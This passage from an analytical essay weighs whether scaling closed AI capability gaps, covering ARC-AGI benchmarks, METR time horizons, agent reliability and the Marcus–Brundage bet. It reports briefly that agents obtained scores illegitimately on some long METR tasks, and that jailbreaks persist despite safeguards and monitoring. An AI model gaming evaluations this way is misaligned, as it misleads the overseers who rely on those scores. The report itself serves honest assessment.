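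In 2025 Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues at Stanford asked how good a model could get with only 200 million tokens but unlimited computation. When they repeated the text many times and enlarged the model, it eventually began to memorise the text and got worse at predicting new text. They prevented this with weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, at about thirty times the usual strength. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions helped further. They estimated that the ordinary method would need about five times as much data to match the best result this combination could reach.

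Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University instead changed the training task. They trained diffusion language models, which fill in words hidden at random rather than predicting the next one. Each pass through the text hides different words, so the model has something new to predict. The researchers report that ordinary language models improve little after about four passes through the same text, while diffusion models kept improving for about a hundred. With plenty of computation and little text, the diffusion models overtook the ordinary ones.

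Both gains depend on using far more computation per word of text, so scale contributed, but only in combination with a change of method. The methods weren't new principles of learning. Weight decay and averaging several networks both date from around 1990, and diffusion language models were a few years old. This fits the broad reading with a recent date. Still, a fivefold saving is small next to a 270,000-fold difference, covering only 0.7 of the 5.4 orders of magnitude.

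### Sutskever's claim

In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said that models generalise dramatically worse than people, which he considered a more basic problem than the amount of data models need. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every problem and technique, and becomes one of the best. The other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are an even more extreme version of the first.

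He accepted that evolution could explain why people learn to see and move easily. But our ancestors didn't do algebra or write software, and people still learn both quickly and reliably. He concluded that people may have a better learning algorithm.

The argument about evolution is good, but it doesn't rule out that evolution supplied general abilities, such as handling objects and plans, which people reuse in mathematics. The claim about generalisation is harder to assess because Sutskever gave anecdotes rather than measurements. In one, a coding model fixes a bug but introduces another, then brings back the first when told about the second. Models have become much better at programming since then.

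In his own interview with Patel a few months later, Amodei argued that pretraining falls somewhere between evolution and what a person learns in a lifetime, because a network starts from random numbers. On this view, the usual comparison is wrong, and a child learning something new should be compared with what a trained model can pick up within its context window.

### Chollet's definition and his first two tests

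The best-known tests of learning after training come from François Chollet, an AI researcher who published "On the Measure of Intelligence" in 2019 while at Google. He argued that skill at a fixed task is a poor measure of intelligence, because enough practice or built-in knowledge can produce any level of skill. A program that plays Go very well after millions of games may be a worse learner than a person who plays decently after ten. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, taking into account what the system already knew and how much experience it needed.

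He released a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, along with the definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a rule, such as filling in every enclosed area, turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help.

For five years, scale hardly helped either. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. GPT-4.5, a much larger model, reached about 10%, while people scored over 95%, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*.

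In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within the test's $10,000 spending limit. A version that used 172 times as much computation scored 87.5%. Chollet, whom Willison (2024) quotes, called this a surprising and important step and said all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, which have the same format as the test puzzles but different rules.

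This result fits the strict reading poorly and the broad reading better, because the jump came with reinforcement learning and longer thinking. Chollet read it the same way, writing in the abstract of his 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

The human figure of over 95% overstates how well people do on average. It is based on two people, who scored 97% and 98%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study of 1,729 people recruited online, who averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles.

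Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. People need about five minutes for each one, compared with about 30 seconds for the old ones. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation kept only puzzles that at least two ordinary people had solved, out of up to ten who tried each one. The best entry in the 2025 contest solved 24%. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%, according to the ARC Prize leaderboard.

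It is unclear how much of that rise came from better learning. A company can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the ones that worked, millions of times. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's staff write that they believe something like this happened with both sets, whether or not anyone intended it. When they tested Google's Gemini 3, its reasoning referred to colours by the code numbers used in ARC files, although the prompt hadn't mentioned them. A model that has practised on millions of similar puzzles may solve a new one from few examples, but Chollet wanted to exclude skill gained through that much practice.

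Other researchers use the puzzles to test how little training data a system needs. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small transformer that he trained from scratch on about a thousand puzzles in an hour and a half. It scored well above GPT-4.5 without training on any web text. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, reached 35.7% on a public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a program that searches for short rules and contains no neural network.

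These systems' gains came from their methods rather than their size. However, they can only solve grid puzzles, and their designers chose methods that suit such puzzles. It is still unclear whether the same ideas would let a general model learn from less text.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. Nobody explains the rules or even the goal. The player has to work out both by experimenting, and win several levels that build on one another. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Most take a person a few minutes.

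The test measures how many actions the player needs. For each level the score is

(human actions ÷ model's actions)²

The human baseline comes from a mid-ranked player among those who finished the level. If that player took 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap stops a model from making up for failures by finishing other levels very quickly. Random guessing therefore earns almost nothing.

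The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

At launch, the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored below 1% in a later analysis of 160 games they played, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later.

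### GPT-6 Astra

In September ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra on 55 games it keeps private. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter", a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction.

Astra also needed less experience than people did. In an adapter run that scored 98.6%, it used fewer actions than the median human finisher on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. Before the launch, the foundation's staff expected that even a model able to finish the games would need many more tries than a person, so action efficiency would still separate people from AI. They now see something closer to an on-off pattern, in which a model that understands how a game works plays it about as efficiently as a person.

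Astra's notes show some of how it did this. It used a compact shorthand for each game to record where things were, what each control did and which moves should come next. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found this "*extraordinarily* vindicating", since he had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He added that nobody knows how robust the ability is. His point about symbols is fair, but Astra seems to have invented the notation itself, whereas critics of scaling usually expected that people would have to build in the symbolic machinery.

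### What the harness contributed

With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. OpenAI had examined a similar set-up in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest part of the history once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old history, Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled.

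| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games, which are easier) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of the improvement between July and September must have come from the model, because similar settings took Sol only to 38.3%, and on easier games. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore overstates the harness's role. The harness still accounts for 37 of Astra's points, which is a lot for a change that teaches the model nothing about the games.

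According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet had already said that he accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost, but not harnesses made for the benchmark. An early experiment shows why he excludes such harnesses. With a harness built by people who knew some of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The extra skill came from the people who built the harness and didn't carry over.

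The adapter arguably gives the fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking two moves ago. The foundation still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and it now publishes both scores.

### The cost and the uncounted experience

The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game. Human testers got about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. The foundation points out that most of this money pays for people's time. Electricity equal to the energy a brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. Keeping the reasoning also made Astra cheaper to run, since it no longer had to work out the rules again at every move.

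The score counts actions but not computation. This is deliberate, because the test is supposed to measure how much contact with a new situation a learner needs, and because in many real tasks it is worth using more computation to avoid a bad attempt, as when a doctor chooses a treatment or an engineer tests a rocket. "More efficient than people" therefore applies only to experience of the game, not to energy or money.

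The score also doesn't count what Astra learned beforehand, which should matter under Chollet's definition. If OpenAI had trained it on thousands of invented games of this type, its speed on a new one would be less impressive. The foundation tried to guard against this by making the private games unlike the public ones, but a company could still build its own varied collection. Chollet had expected companies to target the test, as they had done with ARC-AGI-2. The result shows that a current model can learn new games of this kind from very little experience, but OpenAI has not said enough about Astra's training for outsiders to judge how much prior practice that took.

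The foundation itself doesn't call Astra AGI. It notes that the games are small and closed, with rules that always work the same way, unlike most of the real world. The games are also short. On EBR-bench, where one game takes a person hours, models improved only modestly with ten games of practice.

### Newer models and Chollet's forecasts

Other companies caught up within weeks. By mid-November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%. Faisal reports that Fable 5.2 also has the best score with the standard harness, 81.2%. Even recent smaller models are far behind. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4% and Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the family, only 2.8%, although Haiku solves 61% of ARC-AGI-2. The gap looks like an effect of scale, but Anthropic hasn't published the models' sizes, and it may also have trained them differently.

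Chollet has shortened his forecasts more than once. In 2025 he told Patel he had cut his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five. Commenters replying to intenex on Hacker News recalled that in February 2026 he expected models to take about a year to master ARC-AGI-3. They took less than six months. After Astra's results, he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought his AGI forecast forward again, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

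It is less clear whether he has changed his mind about what is missing. The foundation's paper, which he co-wrote in the spring, argues that models, unlike humans, reason well only in fields where they have plenty of knowledge and where something can check their answers exactly. Astra's success is evidence against the need for plenty of knowledge, at least if OpenAI didn't train it on similar games. It doesn't settle whether models need exact checking, because the player can clearly see when an ARC-AGI-3 level is over.

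ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is meant to test whether models can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. If the leading models score near zero at first, as before, then efficient learning in small games is a narrower ability than Chollet's original definition suggests.

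## Reliability over long tasks

The games that GPT-6 Astra learned so quickly take a person a few minutes. Most paid work takes longer, and an agent that makes a mistake early may spend days building on it.

People usually explain the worry about long tasks with the same arithmetic as for long calculations. If each step succeeds with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. For 100 steps, that is about 37% at 99% per step and about 90% at 99.9%. In 2023, LeCun used this arithmetic to argue that models that write one token at a time were doomed.

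This calculation assumes that no mistake can be repaired. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten. Only 0.1% of its steps then leave an uncorrected mistake, so it completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time. Programmers routinely correct their work this way, because failed tests reveal mistakes. But some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, and an agent can't fix a mistake it hasn't noticed.

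The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose an agent makes no errors on nine tasks out of ten and gets 10% of the steps wrong in the tenth. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it now completes about 90% of 100-step tasks, because its errors are concentrated in a tenth of them.

### Following a plan without making one

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many steps a model can take before its chance of making no errors drops to 50%. If the model has probability p of getting each step right, that number is ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p).

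| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

When a model's accuracy on each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, it can manage tasks ten times as long, though the same rise on an ordinary test would look like stalled progress.

One experiment measured execution separately from planning by giving models a list that paired words with numbers. At each turn, the prompt named the words to look up, and the model had to add their numbers to a running total. The model needed no knowledge or plan of its own. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than small ones, even when the small ones were nearly perfect on the first turn.

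Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on. Long inputs were part of the cause, but the models also made more errors on the next turn when the researchers edited the history to contain more wrong answers, apparently because models learn to continue text in keeping with what came before. Larger models were no less affected by earlier mistakes, but models trained to think before answering were mostly unaffected. GPT-5 with thinking carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn, while the next best model carried out 432.

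The experiment shows that pⁿ can overestimate reliability as well as underestimate it, although adding up numbers from a list is very different from office work and gives an agent few signs of error, such as a crashing program. The result also helps explain Meyerson's success with the twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi, since a model asked for one move at a time never has a long record of its own errors in its context.

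### How METR measures time horizons

Real tasks don't divide into equal steps, so METR measures their length by how long they take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A later version of the task set has 228. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result.

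METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has no reliable timings and relies on expert estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

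P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when METR introduced the measure, came very close to this example, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

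A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. It doesn't mean that an agent can replace two hours of an employee's day, because the people METR timed started each task without knowing the project, as a new freelancer would. Someone who knew the project might need much less time.

### From one hour to a working week

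| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (newer set of tasks) | September 2026 | about a working week |

In March 2025, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) recalculated the trend with its larger set of tasks and got a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest figure as about 3.6 months. Faisal takes this figure and the result for Astra from reporting on METR's November update. So the horizon has grown faster than the original trend implied.

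METR trusts its measurements least on the longest tasks. Its 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that METR had few very long tasks, that it had often guessed how long they would take a human, and that the best models were solving most of the tasks it had. In May METR put a notice on its chart saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

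The November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added much longer tasks, but most of the human completion times for these tasks are estimates. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers also threw out at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on older tasks of more than eight hours, because the agent had got the score illegitimately.

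*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much METR's results depend on its estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, as expected, since an error that multiplies every task's time by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. An error that affected only the long tasks could change it. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

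Equal multiples of human time aren't equal increases in difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If anything, this makes the recent growth more impressive than it looks on the chart.

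### Ord's half-life

Half the time is not good enough for most jobs. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to work out what an agent can do at higher success rates. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life:

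P(success) = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes a one-day task half the time would complete a two-day task a quarter of the time. If h is the agent's 50% horizon, meaning the length of task it completes half the time, its horizon at success rate p is h × ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5). The table shows these horizons for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The last column shows how long the horizon at each higher success rate would take to reach 40 hours if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months.

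| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Longest task | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 13 hours | 6 months |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 6 hours | 10 months |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 35 minutes | 22 months |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 3.5 minutes | 34 months |

With the seven-month doubling time of 2025, Ord had put the wait for 99% at about four years.

The model fitted METR's first results well. It predicts an 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, and the measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which is within the margin of error. Ord's curve fitted the results for six agents about as well as METR's did, with one adjustable number instead of two. People did better on long tasks than the model predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so the model predicts a success rate of about 6% at twelve hours, but the measured rate was more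 than 20%. Ord thought that people might be better at recovering from mistakes, or that the figures might combine results from stronger and weaker people.

Fergus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and found that agents' failure rate appeared to fall as a task went on. In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and agreed that the rate probably wasn't constant.

That conclusion may overcorrect. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that an agent's failure rate can appear to fall over time even if it doesn't fall within any task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Its average success rate is 45% on four-hour tasks and 36% on eight-hour tasks. The agent seems to become more reliable after the fourth hour only because nearly all the long tasks it can still complete are of the second kind. Ord had mentioned this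 possibility in a 2025 footnote. METR's data suggest that real tasks are mixed in this way. Of the tasks that take around two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao avoids the problem by looking at repeated attempts. If the failure rate is constant within each task, two successes on a one-hour task should be as likely as one success on a two-hour task. If the two successes are more likely, the failure rate is rising as the task goes on. In METR's older data, they were more likely for all five leading models. In the newer data, they were more likely for nine models out of ten, but for none when Zhao used only the tasks that people had been timed on. Even the older result has two possible explanations. Errors may accumulate within a task, or difficulty for an AI may grow faster than human time does. Telling these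 apart would require testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

Ord's rule remains a fair guide to the 80% horizon but is much less reliable at 99%. If the failure rate falls over the course of a task, more of the failures come early, and the 99% horizon is shorter than the rule predicts. With the curves Hamilton fitted to the best models, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would have a 99% horizon of between 2 and 22 minutes. Someone who gives an agent an unfamiliar task faces those odds whether the falling failure rate comes from the agent or from the mixture of tasks.

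METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would depend heavily on their quality. If one task in a hundred were broken, even a perfect agent would score only 99%. METR expects the trend at high success rates to resemble the one at 50% and 80%, which is plausible but untested.

### Consistency and robustness

A user may also want to know whether an agent that succeeded yesterday will succeed today. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University measured agents' reliability separately from their accuracy. They tested consistency by repeating the same tasks, and robustness by rewording the instructions, making tools fail and changing details of the software environment. They also checked whether agents could tell when they were likely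 to be wrong, and how much harm the agents' errors did.

Researchers tested 14 models, released over about 18 months, on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. Accuracy rose a good deal over that period, but reliability rose only a little. It improved roughly half as fast as accuracy on the general tasks and roughly a seventh as fast in customer service. A company that replaced its agent based on accuracy alone could easily have overestimated how much more reliable the new one would be.

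An agent that fails the same tasks every time is perfectly consistent, so consistency is useful only when the agent is also accurate. The scores also come from models that predate the big improvements of mid-2026.

METR's repeated attempts show that agents are less erratic on software tasks than the half-life suggests. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of METR's sets of attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the outcomes had been independent. Zhao also cites Alfredo Merlet Echavarría's calculation of the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row. That length was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, whereas a constant failure rate would make it four times shorter. A lot of the agents' unreliability comes from particular tasks they can't do, which users can learn to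 avoid.

### Reliability at work

AI companies have begun to publish how well agents do tasks that their own staff needed done, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does this for its researchers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They managed 79% of the jobs that involved checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the models. Fortune (2026) had reported in September that a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful OpenAI tasks on which agents worked for four to eight hours.

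In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared figures from OpenAI and Google with the horizons expected from METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, he estimated the horizon on real work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google. The expected horizons were 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. He said little about Anthropic, which has published less. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

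The gap is probably real, and OpenAI itself accepts that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. But the multiples are uncertain. Naam didn't have METR results for the same models, so he estimated them from a general index of AI capability. The comparison is also between clean, self-contained tasks and employees' requests, some of which may have been unclear or impossible.

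If agents at OpenAI complete a little under half of tasks that take about three hours, their 50% horizon is somewhat under three hours. Their 80% horizon of 16 minutes is about a tenth of that, whereas Ord's rule would give a third and METR's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet give a quarter. The comparison is rough, because the two OpenAI figures may not cover quite the same tasks. But compounding error can't fully explain failures on tasks this short, and the comparison suggests that in real work agents often fail them for reasons that have little to do with length, such as not knowing what a colleague meant.

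Some of METR's new tasks call for judgement. In one, models designed tests of AI that METR's researchers might use, and the staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the models are improving. METR rated the best design, by Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. There are too few of these tasks to fit a trend.

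### What makes the horizons longer

No single method accounts for the growth. In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, increasing size alone helped models carry out more steps, which fits the strict reading. Larger models still repeated the pattern of their own errors, but training models to think first mostly prevented this, which fits the broad reading.

The harness matters more as tasks get longer, because each compaction may drop the reason an earlier fix failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes how the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, now keeps notes from one context window to the next and can search earlier windows for anything the notes left out. On OpenAI's own database migration tasks, Astra scored 63.9%, against 42.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of longer computer work, the score rose from 65.7% to 72.6%, and the work took about half as long. OpenAI credits the new model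 to a combination of pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Gains from larger context windows on EdgeBench also suggest that access to earlier context helps with long tasks.

On software tasks that a program can check, the gap is closing smoothly at a 50% success rate, and faster than in 2025. The 80% horizon has grown at almost the same rate, so it remains several times shorter than the 50% horizon. Nobody has measured the trend at 99%, the level at which people could stop checking the work. On the messier tasks inside the companies, agents are reliable for minutes rather than days. The progress so far has come from larger models, more reinforcement learning and better harnesses, as the loose reading predicts, and has not needed a new principle of learning.

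## Whether the closed gaps are a fair guide to the open ones

The argument from past failures has four premises: many gaps have closed, scale closed them, the remaining gaps are of the same kind, and enough further scale is available. The table shows the evidence for the first two. Level 1 means that models pass the original test, level 2 that they also pass new and altered versions, and level 3 that they use the ability when nothing in the question points to it.

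| Gap | Declared | Closed, and at what level | What closed it | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short sums | 2020 | By 2025, level 2 | More pretraining | Strict |
| Long multiplication | 2023 | From 2024, level 2 up to about nine digits, and further with tools | Written steps, reinforcement learning, tools | Broad if dated to 2022; loose |
| Competition mathematics | 2021 | 2024–25, level 2 | Better data, written steps, repeated attempts, reinforcement learning | Broad if dated to 2022; loose |
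| Planning with blocks | 2022 | Level 1 in 2024, mostly level 2 by late 2025 | Reinforcement learning | Broad; loose |
| False-belief stories | 2022 | Level 1 in 2023, mostly level 2 by 2025, not level 3 in the models tested | Size, instruction tuning, reinforcement learning | Partly strict; broad; loose |
| Learning after training | 1989 | Open, with modest gains since July 2026 | Stronger models that take better notes | Loose so far |
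| Learning a new task from little experience | 2019 | September 2026, level 2, in small games | Undisclosed training and a better harness | Loose; perhaps broad |
| Learning language from little text | Long-standing | Open | Nothing yet | None |
| Reliability over long tasks | 2023 | Open at 99% success; about a working week at 50% | Larger models, reinforcement learning, harnesses | Loose so far |

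The first premise is true. Several gaps that serious people called fundamental have closed, some within two or three years. But how much we can infer from this about the open gaps depends on how the closed ones came to be on the list.

### Which failures people remember

A failure becomes famous when anyone can reproduce it in a minute and see that the answer is wrong. Such a failure is also easy to train away, because a company can generate a million similar problems and have a program mark them. Something like this probably happened with the ARC puzzles. So the gaps people argue about are largely the ones developers are best placed to close. A weakness that takes a month to show up and an expert to recognise rarely gets a benchmark or becomes well known.

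People also forget failures that lasted. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice could make an image network name the wrong object. Language models are similarly vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts worded to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. Progress fell short of the forecasts on one of the four benchmarks in Steinhardt's 2021 forecasting contest, the one made of images altered to fool the model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still has a section on jailbreaks, and also covers safeguards that act while the model runs, monitoring after launch and action against users' accounts. A company would have less need for these measures if training had made the model robust.

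Models also continue to give confident false answers. They invent facts less often than GPT-2 did, but in late 2026 a careful user still has to check names, dates and references. Scale and better training have reduced both problems without eliminating either. Both problems resemble the open gap in reliability more than arithmetic does, because the model can usually do the right thing but doesn't always do it.

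Selection also makes scale look worse than a full count would, because critics list what models fail at today and so leave out abilities that arrive before anyone thinks to ask for them. In 2018, hardly anyone complained that language models could not pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, and then GPT-3 could.

### What the count is worth

Pierre-Simon Laplace, a French mathematician of the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, worked out a simple rule for predicting from a track record. If something has happened s times in n trials, and one knows nothing else about it, the chance that it happens next time is

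(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

To get the chance of several successes in a row, one adds each success to the record before calculating the next and multiplies the results. Suppose critics named ten gaps and all ten closed. The chance that the next three all close is

11/12 × 12/13 × 13/14 = 79%

Now suppose someone remembers four more gaps from the same years that are still open, so that ten out of fourteen have closed. The chance becomes

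11/16 × 12/17 × 13/18 = 35%

Nothing about the models has changed between the two calculations. Four forgotten failures are enough to turn a good bet into a poor one.

Neither figure is a forecast, because Laplace's rule treats gaps like draws from an urn, which they aren't. For one thing, they don't close independently. Written steps and reinforcement learning on checkable answers accounted for much of the progress in multiplication, mathematics and planning, so those three closures are closer to one success than to three. If the ten closures came from three methods, the record is three out of three, and the chance that the next three gaps all close falls from 79% to 57%.

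The open gaps are also harder on average than those on the original list, because they have outlasted every method that closed the others. However, the rule counts a gap that has not closed yet as a failure. A gap that is open in 2026 may close in 2027, and the same count in 2021 would have recorded competition mathematics as a failure. The number of gaps is also partly a matter of taste, since arithmetic can be counted once or split into addition and multiplication.

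### A list that nobody can change afterwards

The best protection against selective memory is to write the list first. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, did this on 30 December 2024. Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who had just left OpenAI after six years. They named ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027:

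- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write obituaries up to the standard of the New York Times, with no invented facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert
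- write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize
- write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar
- make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize
- turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

The book, the screenplay and the discovery must involve little or no human help. A panel of judges will decide what is technically feasible at modest cost, with a suggested budget of about a million dollars of computation and ten person-weeks of work per task. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, but using ten entirely separate systems is not.

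Marcus is betting $2,000 against Brundage's $20,000, with both stakes going to charity. At those odds, Brundage would need to be at least 91% sure of winning for the bet to make financial sense. But both men promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

The bet has more than a year to run, and the evidence so far is mixed. In November 2026, Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean. That makes formalising proofs look well within reach, although the judges' test may require success on all of twenty papers from different fields. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games quickly, but the games were small. Success on the obituaries and legal briefs depends on avoiding confident false answers, which have been a persistent problem.

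Even if Brundage gets all seven other tasks, he still needs the book, the screenplay or the discovery. His best candidate for a discovery is the Navier–Stokes proof, which OpenAI's agents produced, rather than the Riemann hypothesis proof, which a mathematician worked on with Claude. The judges would have to accept mathematics as science and decide how much OpenAI's agents owed to other people's work. Before most of this happened, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* together gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

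An earlier list, *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, includes a physical task, in which a robot must unload a dishwasher and stack the dishes in a cabinet without breaking any, in less than 120% of the time a person takes. It also includes scoring above 80% in every subject of the MMLU exam. Practice questions for an exam are far easier to produce than practice kitchens, so a list made only of tasks that can be typed into a chat window will make progress look more general than it is. Marcus and Brundage left physical tasks out because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics and neither wanted the bet to depend on hardware.

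Their bet therefore tests the first premise fairly well for work done on a computer, apart from three tasks that almost no one can do. It doesn't test the second premise, because Brundage wins regardless of what kind of system does the work.

### How much of it was scale

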